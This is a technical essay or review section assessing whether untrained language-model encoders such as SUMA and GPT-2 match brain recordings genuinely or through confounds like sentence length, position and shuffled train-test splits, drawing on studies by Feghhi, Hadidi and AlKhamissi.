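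The response tests even count somewhat against an encoder that is not shaped by experience. The language network is defined by its preference for sentences over non-words. Someone who knows no English cannot tell that "politician" is a word and "bonter" is not, so some part of the system must have learned the difference. In SUMA, the tokenizer learned it. A defender of the generic encoder could argue that an earlier stage of the brain does this learning, such as the areas that recognise written or spoken words, but then the language network's preference for real words would come from its input rather than its architecture.

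## The case that simple confounds explain the scores, and the stricter tests of 2025

SUMA's brain scores, the main evidence for the generic encoder, come largely from recordings that other researchers had already begun to question. In 2024 Feghhi and colleagues examined Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, the three recordings that shaped SUMA's design. They concluded that untrained models score well by encoding a few simple properties of the text, such as how long a sentence is and where it comes in a passage. Properties like these, which predict brain activity and are also encoded in the model, are called confounds.

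### A model with no words in it

To measure how much closeness in time raises scores under a shuffled split, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of text-free features called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). Each sentence starts with its own column, which holds a 1 for that sentence and a 0 for all others. They then blur these columns within each passage. With the blur that worked best on Pereira2018, the first sentence of a four-sentence passage gets roughly 0.35, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15 in the passage's four columns. The last sentence gets the same numbers in reverse, and sentences from other passages get zeros in those columns. The features therefore record only which sentences people read close together.

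On shuffled splits, OASM predicted Pereira2018 better than trained GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 81.5% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in that dataset's larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. On Blank2014, it explained about a hundred times as much variation as GPT2-XL. The effect was weaker on Fedorenko2016, whose electrodes record faster signals, but OASM still did about 92% as well as GPT2-XL. When whole passages are held out, OASM scores zero because the columns for a test passage contain only zeros during training.

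The type of split also changes which part of a model looks most like the brain. On Pereira2018, GPT2-XL's early and late layers score best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers score best with held-out passages. Layer scores under the two types of split correlate at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. These results suggest that shuffling may also distort comparisons between models, because it doesn't raise all scores by a similar amount.

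Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. When they used held-out passages and each model's best method for combining tokens, they no longer found the main result of the 2021 study. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word did not have significantly higher brain scores on any of the three recordings.

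Their description of the data also suggests why Blank2014 is so vulnerable. Its preprocessing kept only changes with cycles of about 11 seconds to two minutes (0.008 to 0.09 Hz), much longer than the two seconds between scans. This removes the slowest drift but leaves a signal that changes about as fast as an average over the last minute of text.

### Length and position

Holding out whole passages removes the advantage of closeness in time, but untrained GPT2-XL still predicts some brain activity. On Pereira2018, Feghhi and colleagues could predict it as well with five numbers per sentence, one giving its length in words and four marking whether it comes first, second, third or fourth in its passage. In both experiments these five numbers predicted brain activity better alone than together with the untrained network.

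The researchers calculate how much of a model's score such features account for by comparing the features alone, the model alone and the two together. For trained GPT2-XL in the larger experiment, length and position explained 1.47% of the variation in brain responses, the model explained 3.15%, and the two together explained 3.40%. Adding the model to length and position therefore explained another 1.93 percentage points, which is 61% of what the model explained alone. Length and position account for the other 39%. For untrained GPT2-XL, length and position account for 98.4% of what the model explained in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller one. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, adding the untrained network did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel.

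Fedorenko2016 has a value for every word, so the equivalent feature is the word's position in its sentence. Adding untrained GPT2-XL to this feature did not significantly improve predictions for any of the 97 electrodes. On Blank2014, even trained GPT2-XL did not predict significantly better than a constant guess in any of the 60 regions.

Hadidi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a combination of positional signals and word rate. Word rate is the number of words in a sentence or in a two-second stretch of a story. For Blank2014, the positional signal is a ramp that rises at the start of each story and then stays flat, because the brain signal changes in a regular way as a story begins. These features accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained on each of the three recordings.

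Simple features explain the scores of trained models less completely. Adding GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, brings the share explained for trained GPT2-XL to over 85% on Pereira2018. The remainder may underestimate the model's contribution, because a regression on thousands of noisy features from a few hundred sentences tends to overfit, unlike a regression on five clean ones. Hadidi and colleagues list this among their limitations. Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in recordings with more data per person.

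In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) addressed a different worry, that having many features can produce correlations by itself. Parra found that correlations between language models and fMRI responses remain after reducing the number of dimensions. This does not rule out confounds, since length and position need only a few dimensions and could also survive the reduction.

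Hadidi and colleagues also became more careful about what their results imply. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, they attributed theoretically interesting links between models and brains in the three recordings largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". In the journal version, they attribute only "some apparent alignment" to these causes and note that only one of 28 studies using other recordings used shuffled splits.

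A confound can reflect real language processing. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. In one Pereira2018 experiment, the passages tend to organise their information in the same order, so position partly indicates content. Hadidi and colleagues leave open whether the brain responds to position itself or to language that varies with position. They show more firmly that, on these recordings, untrained GPT2-XL explains almost nothing beyond what word count and position explain.

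### How random weights encode length and position

Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained GPT-2 comes to encode sentence length. Its MLP contains a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones close to zero. Before training, the inputs to GELU are centred on zero, so its outputs have a positive average. This gives every token's vector a component in common. The researchers represent a sentence by the sum of its token vectors, so the common component is about twice as large for a sentence of twenty tokens as for one of ten, and a regression can use it to recover the sentence's length.

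GPT-2 adds a vector to each token to mark its position in the text. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but the thirtieth token of every text gets the same one. The second sentences of different passages occupy roughly the same positions, so their sums contain many of the same positional vectors. The regression can learn the typical brain activity during a second sentence and use it to make predictions for passages that were not in its training data.

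### The SUMA team's reply

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested SUMA against this criticism in their 2024 paper. On Pereira2018, sentence length and position predicted only a small part of what SUMA predicted. They also shuffled the text's tokens or replaced them with the same number of random tokens. Scores fell on some recordings, and the team concluded that simple properties of the input did not explain SUMA's performance.

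SUMA's design makes the first result unsurprising. It has no positional vectors and no MLP, and the team reads its activity from the last token instead of adding up all the tokens. Its activity can still carry some information about sentence length. Sentences in Pereira2018 end in a full stop, which makes up a tenth of a plain average over ten tokens but a twentieth of an average over twenty. This length signal is probably weaker than GPT-2's.

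However, the test does not address the critics' explanation for shuffled splits. They had claimed that length and position explain untrained models' scores when whole passages are held out. They attributed the scores on shuffled splits to closeness in time, which five numbers for length and position cannot capture because they do not identify the passage. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention ten cross-validation splits but do not describe how they made them. Hadidi and colleagues list the SUMA paper among eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so.

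The test with random tokens does not rule out the same explanation. Successive sentences of a passage normally give the model overlapping inputs. If the team drew new random tokens for each sentence, they removed this overlap along with the meaning, so the score should fall whether SUMA had been using the language or only recognising the passage. Shuffling is even less informative, because SUMA's first pass gives the last token the same result whatever the order of the tokens before it.

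On Fedorenko2016, untrained models kept high scores even with random tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this is because most words in that recording occur only once. An untrained model represents each word with a random vector, so a real word it hasn't seen before is hard to tell apart from a random one. This may be right, but it doesn't explain how the regression predicts responses to new sentences at all. On the critics' account, the regression can do so from word position. A random string of the same length shares only its length with the original, and in this recording the length of the text so far gives the position of the current word.

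### What averaging does under a shuffled split

A short calculation shows how SUMA could benefit from closeness in time without any positional encoding. Suppose the model averages the token vectors from the beginning of a passage up to the current sentence, every token has its own independent random vector, and all four sentences have *n* tokens. The averages for the third and fourth sentences then share 3*n* tokens, and their expected correlation is

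(1/4*n*) / √((1/3*n*)(1/4*n*)) = √(3/4) ≈ 0.87

Similarly, the averages for the first and fourth sentences have a correlation of √(1/4) = 0.5. Averages from two passages with no tokens in common have a correlation of about zero. These values are approximate because real passages share words like "the" and SUMA's attention weights tokens unevenly. But the resulting features are much like OASM's, similar within a passage and dissimilar between passages.

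The overlap may be larger in practice. Hadidi and colleagues found that in the 2021 study, the models' input for Pereira2018 accidentally included earlier passages on the same topic. It is unclear whether the SUMA team's input also included them.

This would help to explain where SUMA does well. Its lead over GPT2-Medium, the best trained model, depends on which recordings the average includes:

| Recordings included | SUMA | Trained GPT2-Medium |
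|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| Without Blank2014 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| Without Blank2014 and Wehbe2014 | 0.320 | 0.347 |

SUMA falls behind when Blank2014 and Wehbe2014 are excluded. These are the two continuous-story datasets, where slow signals can help most. An untrained network scoring 0.320 is still close to a trained one, but part of that closeness comes from Pereira2018, where a shuffled split would also help SUMA.

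### The group's own retest

In their 2025 paper *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues adopted much of the criticism. They proposed two criteria for a sound brain score. It should drop when the model receives random tokens instead of the real text, and the model should be able to predict responses to new material. They therefore held out entire topics or stories, citing Feghhi and colleagues on how the choice of train-test split affects the result. They also reduced the number of localized units from 4,096 to 128 and replaced Wehbe2014 with Narratives, a set of fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.

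Holding out topics on Pereira2018 cut the scores of trained models in half and those of untrained models by more than half. So the choice of split had favoured untrained models, as the critics suspected. Untrained models still reached about 50% of the trained models' score, which the team considers significant.

They then compared several kinds of untrained network, each with two blocks. Transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (GRU and LSTM) and even a plain average of the tokens all scored higher than networks that process only the last token. This confirms the 2024 finding that combining tokens matters most. The comparison did not include SUMA, so its score under the stricter splits is unknown.

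Training now makes a clear difference, whereas in 2024 an untrained network had the highest average score of all. The team followed eight Pythia models, a family whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Brain scores stayed near their untrained level for roughly the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply, and peaked at about 2 to 8 billion. They then levelled off or declined over the rest of the 300 billion tokens. The rise followed the models' progress on grammar tests more closely than their progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

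The untrained Pythia models also did slightly better than chance on the grammar tests, which the team sees as parallel to the models' brain scores. Sentence length could contribute to this result too. These tests often check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it will tend to favour the sentence with fewer tokens. If the grammatical sentence is the shorter one slightly more often than not, the model will score above chance without having learned any grammar.

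The 2025 paper also concludes that models can still improve considerably on these recordings. The team's scores for SmolLM2-360M, a small trained model, varied widely by dataset. Depending on how long it had trained, the model reached 96% to 114% of the estimated ceiling on Pereira2018 and 47% to 63% on Tuckute2024, but 6% to 26% on Blank2014 and at most 5% on Narratives. SUMA's 2024 score on Blank2014 was 270% of the ceiling.

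### Why positional encoding helped in 2025

In 2024 the team left positional encoding out of SUMA because it brought no improvement. But in 2025 the best untrained network was a transformer block with attention and static positional encoding, which adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, as GPT-2 does. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this encoding lets the network track how a sentence unfolds over time, and that this tracking helps make its representations brain-like.

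The two results may not conflict, because they probably concern different kinds of encoding. SUMA's design started from a LLaMA block, and LLaMA uses rotary encoding, which changes how strongly tokens attend to each other but adds nothing to their values. A transformer with rotary encoding also scored lower than one with static encoding in 2025. With static encoding, the output at the last token includes an average of the positional vectors up to that point, which depends on the number of tokens so far. A regression on that output can therefore roughly predict how far into the text the reader is.

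The critics would predict the same improvement. When the splits are shuffled, a network can score well by identifying the passage, so information about position adds little. When topics are held out, identifying the passage no longer helps, but position does because it means the same thing in every passage. Apart from position, length and common words, an untrained network has few regularities that carry over to new topics.

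Untrained models score 50% as high as trained ones, which is also compatible with both views. Averaged over the two experiments in Pereira2018, Feghhi and colleagues' five numbers for length and position explain 65% as much variation as trained GPT2-XL does when passages are held out. An untrained model could therefore reach half the trained score by encoding only length and position.

The team's random-token criterion does not separate the two explanations either. Trained models given random tokens scored lower than untrained models given the real text, but nonsense may make a trained model's activity erratic, which could hide whatever it encodes about length and position. Running random tokens of the same length through the untrained models would be a fairer comparison. Adding length and position to the regression, as the critics did, would be more direct. If the best 2025 network still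 improved the predictions on held-out topics, its architecture would be contributing something these confounds can't explain.
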